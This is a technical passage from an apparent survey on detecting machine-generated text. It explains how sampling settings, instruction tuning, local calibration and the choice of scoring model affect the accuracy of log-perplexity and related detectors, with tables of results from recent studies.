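It also shows what a change of scoring model can achieve. The entropies belong to the sources, so a new scoring model alters only the divergences. According to Kashtan and Kipnis, the most powerful test uses the scoring model that maximises

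divergence of human text − divergence of machine text

They credit the proof to a companion paper that was still in preparation. They also argue informally that the generator itself can be the worst choice of scoring model if it resembles human writing more closely than any other candidate does.

The argument works, for instance, when the candidates differ from human usage in the same direction as the generator but by more, and it fails for a candidate that differs in the opposite direction. Suppose people choose one of two words 50% of the time, the generator chooses it 40% of the time, and a candidate scoring model gives it a 65% probability. The generator is closer to human usage, as the argument requires, but the difference in divergence is 0.02 with the generator as scoring model and −0.08 with the candidate. In most published tests, detection improves when the generator scores its own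 text.

Experiments in the same paper suggest that human text had the higher total when the machine was ChatGPT. A human editor added, removed or rephrased sentences in 18 author biographies by GPT-3.5 Turbo, after which 10% to 29% of the sentences were human-written. Kashtan and Kipnis computed the log-perplexity of each sentence and combined the results in a test that is sensitive to a few very surprising sentences. The edited version scored higher than the original in all 18 cases. At the usual 5% significance level, the test flagged 12 edited and 3 unedited biographies with Microsoft's small Phi-2 as the scoring model, and 6 edited and no unedited ones with GPT-2.

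### How truncated sampling lowers both scores

Machine text looks predictable partly because many generators never sample from their full distribution. In the fourth row of the table, the generator may use only its two most likely tokens. These held 80% of the total, so rescaling raises their probabilities from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.625 and 0.375. The entropy falls from 1.14 to 0.66, but the scoring model still assigns 20% to the excluded tokens, which adds a divergence of −ln 0.8 = 0.22. Expected log-perplexity, the sum of the two, therefore falls from 1.14 to 0.88, and expected log-rank falls from 0.44 to 0.26. The machine's text is now more predictable by log-perplexity than either person's, although the person who prefers the usual wording has a slightly lower log-rank.

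A temperature below 1 has a similar effect without excluding any token. The generator raises each probability to the power of 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which favours the likely tokens. A temperature above 1 shifts probability towards the unlikely tokens.

The rescaling also distorts the text, because the divisor changes from one position to the next. In the example, the generator divides by 0.365, the sum of the squared probabilities. It would divide by 0.25 at a position with four equally likely tokens, and by nearly 1 where one token is almost certain. *TempTest* (2025), a detector by Kempton, Burrell and Cheverall, looks for this distortion.

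Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, measured how much such settings affect detection. They took 2,000 human texts from the RAID collection and had Llama-3.2-3B, a raw text predictor, write a counterpart to each under 37 settings. They ran Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars on the texts, using the generator and its instruction-tuned version as scoring models. The table shows some of the results. The repetition penalty makes a token less likely once it has occurred in the text.

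| Setting | Average perplexity | Fast-DetectGPT AUROC | Binoculars AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 5.0 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Top-p, limit 0.9 | 10.4 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 73.7 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 107.6 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612.5 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

The human texts averaged a perplexity of 14.3, and pure samples from the generator averaged 38.1. Flagging texts below a low perplexity threshold would therefore tend to catch those in the first three rows and miss those in the last three. A few strange texts can distort these averages, so small differences mean little. For instance, the average was 16.0 for k = 50 but 9.6 for k = 75, though k = 75 is the looser setting and should give the higher value.

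At a temperature of 1.1, Binoculars gave the machine text the more human-like score in 98% of pairs. Text generated at the highest temperatures was often obvious nonsense, but a mild repetition penalty of 1.05 affected the scores almost as much. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding a second threshold to Binoculars so that it also flags texts with unusually high scores.

Across the settings, a detector's AUROC tended to fall as the average entropy of the scoring model's predictions rose, with correlations of −0.91 for Binoculars and −0.94 for Fast-DetectGPT. The correlations with perplexity were weaker, at −0.46 and −0.61. Both detectors also did worse when the two scoring models disagreed more, because greater disagreement makes them more likely to classify text as human-written.

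A RoBERTa classifier also did poorly when its training and test texts were generated with different sampling settings. After training on text generated with a repetition penalty, it was only 57% accurate on text generated at temperatures below 1. Training on a mixture of settings raised its accuracy to at least 95% on every setting. But average accuracy dropped to 72% when Dubois and colleagues replaced the human test texts with news articles from another source, so training on the mixture had fixed only the errors caused by differences in sampling settings.

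### Overconfidence after instruction tuning

Chat assistants can produce predictable text even with pure sampling. Developers first train a language model to match the probabilities of words in a huge collection of mostly human text. Instruction tuning then rewards good answers, whether or not the model uses each acceptable wording as often as people do. The tuned model can become overconfident, meaning that it gives too much probability to its most likely tokens. If tuning changed the four probabilities in the example to 0.90, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01, pure samples from the tuned model would have an expected log-perplexity of 0.78 under the untuned model, lower than for any source in the table.

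In *Log-Likelihood, Simpson's Paradox, and the Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues (2026) argue that the likelihood hypothesis holds only when someone has chosen a sampling method that avoids unlikely tokens or when the generator is an overconfident assistant. They draw on *DMAP* (2026), by some of the same researchers, which introduced a way to display the difference between the two cases.

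DMAP lays out the possible next tokens on a line from 0 to 1, most likely first, giving each a stretch equal in length to its probability. In the example, the first token occupies 0 to 0.5, the second 0.5 to 0.8, the third 0.8 to 0.95 and the last 0.95 to 1. At each position in a text, DMAP marks the stretch of the token that occurs, then adds up the marks. Pure samples from the scoring model cover the line evenly, because a token with a stretch of 0.3 occurs 30% of the time. Kempton and colleagues report that text from ChatGPT and the tuned version of Mistral-7B is concentrated at the likely end, while pure samples from the untuned Mistral-7B are concentrated at the unlikely end.

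The likelihood hypothesis is then false for the untuned model, and detectors that rely on it tend to rank human text as more likely to be machine-generated than the model's text. DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars all had AUROCs well below 0.5 on pure samples from untuned versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen3 with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

### Why pure samples looked easy to detect in 2023

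Despite these failures, both simple scores did well on pure samples from untuned models in the DetectGPT comparison of 2023, largely because each generator scored its own text. The machine text's divergence was therefore zero and only its entropy counted, while human text had both an entropy and a divergence. When a substitute model does the scoring, the machine text has a divergence too, and its total may exceed that of the human text. The Lastde paper's results fit this explanation: log-perplexity did clearly worse with GPT-J as a substitute than when the generators scored their own text.

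However, scoring text with the model that generated it isn't always enough to detect it. In 2023, log-rank failed on the Wikipedia paragraphs that LLaMA both generated and scored. Dubois and colleagues found that pure samples from their Llama model had a higher average perplexity than human text, also with the generator available for scoring.

The derivation suggests why this would happen as models improve. A better generator imitates human writing more closely, so the divergence of human text from it shrinks. With a perfect imitation, the divergence would be zero and both sources would have the same entropy, so their expected scores would be equal. Text from an imperfect generator can even have a higher expected score than human text. Pure sampling occasionally picks an odd token, and the generator then continues from an odd context, where its predictions are probably more spread out. The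 human texts in public collections may also have been in a newer model's training data, which would make them unusually easy for it to predict.

Kempton and colleagues, citing the DMAP paper, add that earlier claims that detectors work on any generator came from flawed evaluation data. Whatever the causes, the good results of 2023 are little evidence of how well detection works when a substitute model scores pure samples from a modern untuned model.

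### The simple scores on three models from 2026

Kempton and colleagues tested whether current assistants, the kind of model most people use, are still overconfident enough to detect. They gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 RAID's original prompts, which cover eight kinds of text, and left the sampling settings at their defaults. The scoring model was OPT-125M, the smallest of Meta's OPT models. They used only the first 200 tokens of each text, which removes length as a clue. The test set contained 45,396 texts.

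| Score | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Log-rank | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Binoculars | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The results are worse still when the threshold is strict enough to hold the false-positive rate to 1%. Log-perplexity then caught 5.7% of the GPT-5.4 texts, 2.2% of the Claude texts and 0.1% of the Gemini texts, and log-rank caught 4.9%, 1.6% and 0.06%. Flagging texts at random would catch 1%, so both tests did worse than chance on Gemini's texts.

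On older texts from RAID, with the same scoring model and length limit, log-perplexity had an AUROC of 0.85 for GPT-3.5 and 0.63 for GPT-4. Log-rank had 0.84 and 0.62, and Fast-DetectGPT had 0.96 and 0.79. Kempton and colleagues conclude that detection is getting harder because developers have reduced overconfidence in successive models. The direct evidence for this explanation is the decline in AUROC, which could have other causes.

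For the simple scores, most of the decline had also happened by GPT-4, a model from 2023. Log-perplexity's performance fell by 0.22 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 but only 0.07 more from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4, and it did as well on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as on GPT-4. The kind of text matters too. Kempton and colleagues ran the same test on peer reviews that three models from 2024 wrote about machine-learning papers. Log-perplexity reached 0.64 for GPT-4o, 0.56 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.51 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These results are about as poor as those for the 2026 models.

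### How averaging can hide a real difference

Despite the low AUROCs, Kempton and colleagues think that OPT-125M's predictions for individual tokens contain useful evidence and that averaging loses it.

At each position, the scoring model represents the preceding text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and uses it to compute the next-token probabilities. Similar contexts have similar hidden states. The researchers divided the hidden states from human and GPT-5.4 text into 50 regions and computed each source's average log-perplexity in every region. Overall, human text averaged 3.22 and GPT-5.4 text 3.05, a small gap in the expected direction. The gap was much wider in the largest region, where human tokens averaged 1.78 and GPT-5.4's averaged 1.18. In three of the ten largest regions, GPT-5.4's tokens were harder to predict than human tokens.

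The regions also contain different proportions of the two sources, which can make a consistent difference vanish. Two of the large regions show this well:

| Region | Human tokens | GPT-5.4 tokens | Human log-perplexity | GPT-5.4 log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier contexts | 39,570 | 37,414 | 1.555 | 1.386 |
| Harder contexts | 12,350 | 30,833 | 2.270 | 2.132 |
| Both together | 51,920 | 68,247 | 1.725 | 1.723 |

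GPT-5.4's tokens are clearly more predictable than human tokens within each region, but far more of them occur in the harder contexts, so the two are equally predictable on average. Statisticians call this kind of effect Simpson's paradox. For example, a hospital can have better survival rates than its rival for both mild and severe cases but a worse rate overall, because a larger share of its patients are severe cases. Kempton and colleagues use the term loosely, for any case where differences between regions weaken the average as a test.

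### Local calibration

Their remedy, local calibration, judges each token against what is normal for its region. It compresses the hidden state to 25 numbers and adds the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. One small neural network learns from human texts to predict the mean and spread of −ln p for any such context. Another learns the same from the generator's texts. Each token then contributes

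ln (probability density of its value for the generator / density of its value for people)

and the detector adds up these contributions. Suppose that in some context the networks predict a mean of 3 for people and 2 for the generator, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A token with a value of 2.2 contributes ((2.2 − 3)² − (2.2 − 2)²) / 2 = 0.30, which is evidence for a machine. In a context where the means are 1 for people and 2 for the generator, a value of 1 contributes −0.50. There, a highly predictable token is evidence of a human author, which a raw average can never express.

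The improvement was large. These are the AUROCs on the same texts as before:

| Score | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated log-perplexity | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Calibrated log-rank | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Calibrated Fast-DetectGPT | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Calibrated DMAP | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| DALD | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, calibrated log-perplexity detected 33% of the GPT-5.4 texts, 35% of the Gemini texts and 49% of the Claude texts. Calibration improved log-rank less, perhaps because the networks assume bell-shaped distributions. A token's log-rank is most often exactly 0, which fits a bell curve poorly.

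Calibration needs labelled text from the generator in question, so it loses the main attraction of the simple scores, which is that they need none. Kempton and colleagues mention about 2,000 training texts per source in one place and 500 in another. A calibrated score is a small trained classifier, so it should be compared with other methods that use the same labelled texts. One such method, DALD, fine-tunes the scoring model on the generator's output before applying Fast-DetectGPT, and it did about as well as calibrated log-perplexity. The comparison did not include a fine-tuned RoBERTa or a word-count classifier, either of which might have used the labelled texts better.

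It is also unclear whether calibration works on text from a generator that was not in the training data. When Kempton and colleagues pooled the texts of all three 2026 models, calibrated DMAP reached 0.90 and DALD 0.92, but the same three models had supplied the training texts. The pooled figures are also hard to interpret. On the pooled peer reviews, raw log-perplexity scored 0.79, higher than for any single generator. If the pool had contained the same texts as the single-generator tests, the score would have been the average of those results.

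Kempton and colleagues tested unfamiliar kinds of text by leaving one of the eight kinds out of training each time. Calibrated log-perplexity dropped from 0.96 to 0.84 on GPT-5.4, from 0.91 to 0.86 on Gemini and from 0.94 to 0.84 on Claude. These averages are still far above the raw scores, but the results for GPT-5.4 and Claude varied widely between kinds of text, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.13. They acknowledge that checking text from a new model still requires collecting samples from it and training again.

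### Results that complicate the decline

Newer assistants do not simply become less predictable each year, since models of the same age give different results. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested log-perplexity on three English collections, with Falcon-7B as the scoring model and up to 1,024 tokens per text. The AUROC was 0.76 on HART, whose generators include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o; 0.56 on DetectRL-X, whose generators include DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash; and 0.43 on GEN, which has text by eight open models from 2024 and 2025. Four other scoring models gave 0.37 to 0.54 on GEN, so the low score there was not mainly due to Falcon.

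The averages for GEN hide a large difference between two open models that OpenAI released together in August 2025. Log-perplexity had an AUROC of 0.78 for GPT-OSS-120B but only 0.03 for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, meaning that the smaller model's text was less predictable than the human text in 97% of pairs. Reversing the rule would detect the smaller model's text almost perfectly, but a user who doesn't know which model is the generator can't tell whether to reverse it.

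The same paper confirms that extra length helps little when the averages are too close. When Tang and colleagues scored the first 256 tokens of each text instead of the first 64, log-perplexity's average AUROC over the three collections rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. TempTest, set to detect a temperature of 0.8, did better than log-perplexity on full texts from HART (0.88) and DetectRL-X (0.73), but scored 0.44 on GEN.

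Tang and colleagues also show that the lost evidence can be recovered without labelled training texts. Their detector, CPD, scores every token twice with the same model, first with all the preceding text and then with only the token immediately before it. If the token's probability is 0.40 with the full context and 0.05 with the single token, the fuller context has raised its log-probability by ln 8 = 2.08. CPD subtracts the gain expected at that position under the scoring model, adds up the differences and divides by their expected spread. It reached AUROCs of 0.94 on GEN, 0.92 on DetectRL-X and 0.98 on HART. Even on GPT-OSS-20B it scored 0.78, in the usual direction. None of these generators dates from 2026, so the results don't show how CPD would do on GPT-5.4.

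Fast-DetectGPT did better on a 2026 model in a study of Reddit posts. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, examined whether machine-written posts had replaced human ones. To check their detector, they took 300 real posts from before ChatGPT and had four models write a new post for each title. Fast-DetectGPT, with the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo as the scoring model and up to 512 tokens per post, reached an AUROC of 0.97 on GPT-4o and 0.88 on GLM-5.2, which was released in 2026. Kempton and colleagues had found only 0.63 to 0.80 for Fast-DetectGPT on their three 2026 models.

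GPT-4o appears in both papers, which helps to explain the disagreement. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.97 on GPT-4o's Reddit posts and 0.64 on its peer reviews. This difference of 0.33 cannot come from the generator's age, and it is as large as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4 on RAID. The tests differ in scoring model, text length, subject and the human writing used for comparison. Informal Reddit posts are probably harder to predict than academic reviews, which would make machine text look more predictable by comparison.

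The Reddit results depend heavily on the task. When the four models wrote comments in reply to a post, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell to 0.79 for GPT-4o and to between 0.55 and 0.66 for the other three. Binoculars did better on comments, with 0.94 for GPT-4o and 0.70 for GLM-5.2. Comments may be harder to detect because they are shorter and because the detector isn't given the post the model was answering. GLM-5.2 was harder to detect than GPT-4o on both posts and comments, though, which is consistent with some decline in detectability over time.

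### A test that could settle the question

To find out how much of the decline comes from the models, researchers would need to vary only the generator. They could give identical prompts to assistants from each year since 2022, including several from 2026, and compare the output with a single set of unpublished human texts, both formal and informal. They would also need to score each text with several models, at 200 tokens and at full length. Kempton and colleagues point out that no large public collection covers several years of leading models, so they had to compare results from different datasets.

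If reduced overconfidence is the main cause, log-perplexity and log-rank should detect newer generators' text less well, for every kind of text and every scoring model. Generators of the same age should also give similar results, so contrasts like the one between the two GPT-OSS models would count against this explanation. If the choice of task and human texts matters more, the results should vary mainly between kinds of text.

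Open models allow a more direct check, because researchers can compare an assistant's probabilities with those of the raw predictor it came from. Researchers can also lower the sampling temperature, which should make the text detectable again if it had escaped detection because the model wasn't overconfident. Local calibration still needs a simpler experiment, in which it is trained on two of the three 2026 models and tested on the third.

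## Which language model should do the scoring, and how much its size matters

Log-perplexity and log-rank both require a scoring model. The generator's own probabilities are seldom available, so users usually have to choose a substitute. Many researchers choose a small model, even though the largest one available would presumably resemble a leading assistant more closely. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026), for example, still computes both scores with GPT-2.

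### A test of 23 scoring models

Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2024) found in *Smaller Language Models are Better Zero-shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors* that smaller scoring models work better on average. They tested 23 scoring models with 70 million to 6.7 billion parameters, from the OPT, GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia families, on text from 16 generators ranging from a compressed version of GPT-2 to GPT-4. Each generator continued the first 20 tokens of Wikipedia paragraphs and stories. Each set of texts contained 300 human and 300 machine texts.

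The researchers applied four tests: log-perplexity, log-rank, raw rank, and a perturbation test, a version of DetectGPT's comparison of a text with reworded copies. With log-perplexity, the smallest OPT model (125 million parameters) averaged an AUROC of 0.91 over the 16 generators, while the 6.7-billion-parameter version averaged 0.61. With log-rank, the averages were 0.92 and 0.65. Raw rank depended less on size, averaging 0.85 with the smaller model and 0.76 with the larger.

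Other families followed the same pattern. The average for log-perplexity was 0.58 with GPT-J (6 billion parameters), 0.72 with the largest GPT-2 and 0.88 with the smallest original GPT-2. With Pythia, it rose from 0.64 at 2.8 billion parameters to 0.91 at 70 million. Below about 350 million parameters, size made little difference, and every model averaged between 0.88 and 0.91.

### Results for large and small generators

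These averages combine two very different cases. The table shows the AUROCs of the large and small OPT models for seven of the generators.

| Generator | Log-perplexity, OPT-6.7B | Log-perplexity, OPT-125M | Log-rank, OPT-6.7B | Log-rank, OPT-125M | Perturbation, OPT-6.7B | Perturbation, OPT-125M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ChatGPT | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
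| GPT-3 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| OPT-350M | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| OPT-125M | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

On text from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, the simple scores worked equally well with both scoring models. Log-perplexity had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.95 on GPT-4's text with all 23 scoring models. But the large model failed on text from small generators. Its AUROC on OPT-125M's text was 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

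Six of the 16 generators had fewer than 400 million parameters. These six account for about 70% of the difference between the two models' averages for log-perplexity, while GPT-4, ChatGPT and GPT-3 together account for less than 1%. The difference would have been much smaller with fewer tiny models among the generators.

In the perturbation test, by contrast, the small scoring model did clearly better even on GPT-4's text, with 0.90 against 0.71. The paper's abstract uses a similar comparison, OPT-125M against GPT-J on GPT-4's text, as its main example. The claim that smaller models detect better also dates from a preprint that used only the perturbation test, *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023).

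For log-perplexity and log-rank, the data suggest that a small scoring model is safer when the generator could be of any size, because it also works on text from small generators. It is no better than a large one at detecting text from a large assistant, at least on these Wikipedia paragraphs and stories.

The later *WETBench* (2025), a benchmark of machine-written Wikipedia text, also found that training-free detectors were less accurate on paragraphs by smaller generators, and the gap widened in languages with less training data. Trained detectors were instead 2% to 7% more accurate on text by smaller generators. A classifier that has seen garbled paragraphs in training can easily recognise similar ones, but their odd words raise the log-perplexity, which makes them look human to a log-perplexity test.

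### Why a larger scoring model can reverse the result

As the previous section showed, replacing the scoring model changes only the divergence part of a source's expected log-perplexity. Human text generally has lower log-perplexity under a larger model, but text from a much weaker generator can have higher log-perplexity because the larger model gives low probabilities to that generator's mistakes.

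In an invented example, a story introduces a beekeeper, and many pages later she reaches into a cupboard for her "coat", "veil" or "trumpet". "Coat" is the usual word after such a phrase, "veil" fits a beekeeper, and "trumpet" is unexpected. A small scoring model makes little use of the earlier description and gives the three words probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. A large one gives them 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10.

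| Source | Its own probabilities | Expected log-perplexity, small scoring model | Expected log-perplexity, large scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 1.39 | 0.81 |
| Strong assistant | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Small generator | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.38 |

Under the small scoring model, both machines are more predictable than the person. Under the large one, the small generator is the least predictable of the three because it often ignores the beekeeper and sometimes picks the trumpet. The assistant is more predictable than the person under both models because it uses the earlier description and avoids the unexpected word.

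Mireshghallah and colleagues found this pattern in their averages. With OPT-125M, machine text was more probable than human text whatever the generator's size. With OPT-6.7B, human text became more probable, and text from most generators was about as probable as human text or less probable. The perturbation test has a similar problem. When a scoring model predicts human wording well, replacing some words makes human text less probable too, so the drop no longer distinguishes machine text from human text.

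A scoring model with several billion parameters doesn't always reverse the result. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* compares human and machine continuations using GPT-J and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Under both models, a larger share of human tokens than machine tokens ranked below the top 50, which is the pattern the log-rank test relies on. The difference was larger for Reddit posts and stories than for news.

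### Partly trained models and shared training data

If a close fit to human text causes the reversal, a large model should detect machine-generated text better early in training, before it fits human text closely. Mireshghallah and colleagues tested this with Pythia, whose developers published copies saved during training. They ran the perturbation test on text from 15 generators, excluding GPT-4. The table gives the average AUROCs.

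| Scoring model | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps | After 50,000 steps | After 143,000 steps (complete) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Pythia, 70 million | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

After 1,000 training steps, model size made almost no difference. Over the rest of training, the largest model lost nearly half its AUROC, while the smallest lost nothing. Size therefore seems to matter mainly because it lets a model fit human text more closely. The completed 70-million-parameter model did slightly better than its version from step 1,000, so the paper's claim that the completed version was consistently the worst is too strong.

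They did not repeat the experiment with log-perplexity or log-rank. Those scores hardly depended on the scoring model's size when GPT-4 or ChatGPT was the generator, so stopping its training early might not help much in those cases either.

Shared training data mattered less than size. Each Pythia model also has a version trained on data with duplicate documents removed, and the two versions' averages for log-perplexity never differed by more than 0.01. The scoring model's family made a bigger difference, especially among large models. On OPT-6.7B's text, log-perplexity reached 0.88 when OPT-6.7B did the scoring but only 0.69 with GPT-J, a model of similar size. The differences were smaller among models of about 125 million parameters, with 0.88 for OPT, 0.84 for GPT-Neo and 0.81 for GPT-2. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 came last because its training data overlaps least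 with OPT's.

A small scoring model depends less on a good match with the generator, so it is useful when the generator is unknown. It is somewhat less accurate, though, than a model closely related to the generator.

### The comparison with OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier

The same study includes the smaller of OpenAI's two RoBERTa detectors. Log-perplexity with OPT-125M did better than this classifier on text from all 16 generators, although Mireshghallah and colleagues call the classifier an "oracle" and write that the training-free tests come close to it. The classifier averaged an AUROC of 0.77. On GPT-4's text it reached 0.75, compared with 0.94 for log-perplexity. The gap was smallest for the largest GPT-2, whose text resembles the classifier's training examples. On that text, log-perplexity reached 0.90 and the classifier 0.86.

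The simple score clearly outperformed a trained classifier on text from unfamiliar generators. But we can infer little from this result, or from the classifier's failures in the earlier tests, about classifiers trained on recent and varied text.

### Scoring with commercial models

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Glimpse* that large models can detect text from many generators too, disputing the Mireshghallah preprint. They wanted to score texts with OpenAI's models, but the company's service returned only the probabilities of each token in a text and of a few top alternatives. Log-rank and Fast-DetectGPT also need the rest of the distribution.

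*Glimpse* estimates the missing part, which log-rank needs but log-perplexity does not. In its simplest version, each further probability is a fixed fraction of the one before, chosen so that all the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the three most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.37, 0.24 and 0.11, which leaves 0.28 for the others. A fraction of about 0.72 then gives 0.079 for the fourth token, 0.057 for the fifth and 0.021 for the eighth. If the token in the text has a probability of 0.02, its estimated rank is 8, because 0.021 is the closest value on the list, and it adds ln 8 = 2.08 to the sum of log-ranks.

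Bao and colleagues pooled news articles, stories and medical answers written by five assistants from 2023 and 2024: ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When GPT-3.5 replaced the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo as the scoring model, the average AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.87 for log-perplexity and from 0.83 to 0.87 for log-rank. For ChatGPT's text, log-perplexity's AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.95 on medical answers but fell from 0.96 to 0.92 on news articles.

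Fast-DetectGPT gained more from the commercial models, and the researchers tried it with a wider choice of scoring models:

| Scoring model | Parameters | Average AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, with GPT-J supplying alternatives | 2.7 billion | 0.91 |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.79 |
| OpenAI Babbage | 1.3 billion | 0.92 |
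| OpenAI Davinci | 175 billion | 0.94 |
| GPT-3.5 | Undisclosed | 0.95 |
| GPT-4 | Undisclosed | 0.96 |

Size explains little of this. Babbage is the smallest model in the table but did better than all four open models, and Davinci, with over 100 times as many parameters, improved on it by only 0.02. Phi-2 and GPT-Neo are the same size, but their scores differ by 0.23. Babbage, Davinci and GPT-3.5 come from the same company as two of the five generators, which may have helped. *Glimpse* also puts a prompt in front of the text.

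These results are consistent with the earlier ones for log-perplexity. Large scoring models failed on text from small generators, and none of the five generators Bao and colleagues tested was small. For large generators, the earlier study found no disadvantage in using a large scoring model.

The choice of texts mattered more than the choice of scoring model. With the same GPT-Neo model, log-perplexity scored 0.93 on GPT-4's text in the Mireshghallah study and 0.77 in *Glimpse*. Replacing GPT-Neo with GPT-3.5 raised the lower figure only to 0.80. The *Glimpse* figure pools three kinds of text, which makes the task harder for a raw average like log-perplexity.

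### Newer and instruction-tuned scoring models

A newer open model isn't necessarily a better choice. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) compares three scoring models on Reddit text from 12 generators. GPT-J, from 2021, gave the best results across the methods tested, ahead of Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, both from 2024. The paper attributes this to GPT-J being the stronger model, but GPT-J is generally the weakest of the three at other tasks. It seems at least as plausible that GPT-J did best because it fits human text less closely.

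Instruction tuning has a more consistent effect on the simple scores. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* compares tuned and untuned versions of the same models on DetectRL, so size and original training data stay the same. The figures are averages of AUROC and F1 scores over the benchmark's tasks, where 100 is perfect.

| Scoring model | Log-perplexity | Log-rank | Fast-DetectGPT |
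|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, untuned | 66.4 | 66.8 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 77.5 | 77.4 | 59.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, untuned | 65.7 | 67.2 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 72.5 | 73.4 | 67.6 |

Tuning improved both simple scores by 6 to 11 points, probably because the tuned model's predictions are closer to those of the assistants that wrote the machine texts. Machine text would then diverge less from the scoring model's predictions, while human text may diverge more. Tuning improved Fast-DetectGPT with Gemma but made it worse with Llama, so a scoring model that suits log-perplexity may not suit a corrected score.

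The same paper tested its own implicit reward score with models of several sizes. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 pair did slightly worse than the 1-billion pair (91.1 against 91.8), and Qwen2.5 fell from 73.2 at 0.5 billion parameters to 69.7 at 1.5 billion. *RepreGuard* (2025), a detector that uses a model's internal activations instead of its probabilities, had somewhat similar results. It worked best with Llama 3.1 8B as the scoring model, with an AUROC of 0.947, but the much smaller Phi-2 reached 0.941 and beat most of the 7-billion models. Instruction-tuned versions generally did better there too, though not for Llama 3.1.

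A small scoring model can still be too limited. La Cava and Tagarelli replaced GPT-Neo with GPT-2 in Luminol-AIDetect, their test based on shuffled text. The test then wrongly flagged about six more of every 100 human-written texts (a rise of 0.061 in the false-positive rate), and detection worsened most in languages other than English. They describe GPT-2 as smaller, more centred on English and trained on less varied text, so size may not be the main cause.

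### Adapting the scoring model to the generator

Instead of looking for a scoring model that already resembles the generator, a user can adapt one with samples of the generator's text. Wong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *kNNProxy*, do this without further training. They feed a collection of machine texts to the scoring model and store its hidden state at each position together with the token that came next. To score a new text, they look up the stored contexts most similar to the current one and count which tokens followed them, giving closer matches more weight. The new probability of a token is

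adapted probability = λ × probability under the scoring model + (1 − λ) × weighted share among the retrieved contexts

Suppose the scoring model gives "your" a probability of 0.15, but "your" comes next in 60% of the retrieved contexts by weight. If λ is 0.5, the adapted probability is 0.375, and the token's contribution to the log-perplexity sum falls from 1.90 to 0.98. The method chooses λ separately for each token and relies more on the retrieved contexts when they are close matches.

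Wong and colleagues illustrate the effect with two answers to a question about health care in Kenya. Under Falcon-7B, the human answer had a log-perplexity of 2.66 and GPT-4's answer 2.71, so the human answer looked slightly more machine-written. Adapting the model raised the human answer's log-perplexity to 3.35 and GPT-4's to only 2.99, which corrected the order.

On DetectRL's test across four generators, adaptation raised the AUROC of log-perplexity from 0.63 to 0.97. This was an easy setting for the method because the stored texts came from the benchmark's own training set, which has the same generators and kinds of text. The method also limits how much a single improbable token can affect the score, which contributed to the gain in another experiment. As with local calibration, the fair comparison would be with a classifier trained on the same texts, though that classifier would also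 need human-written texts.

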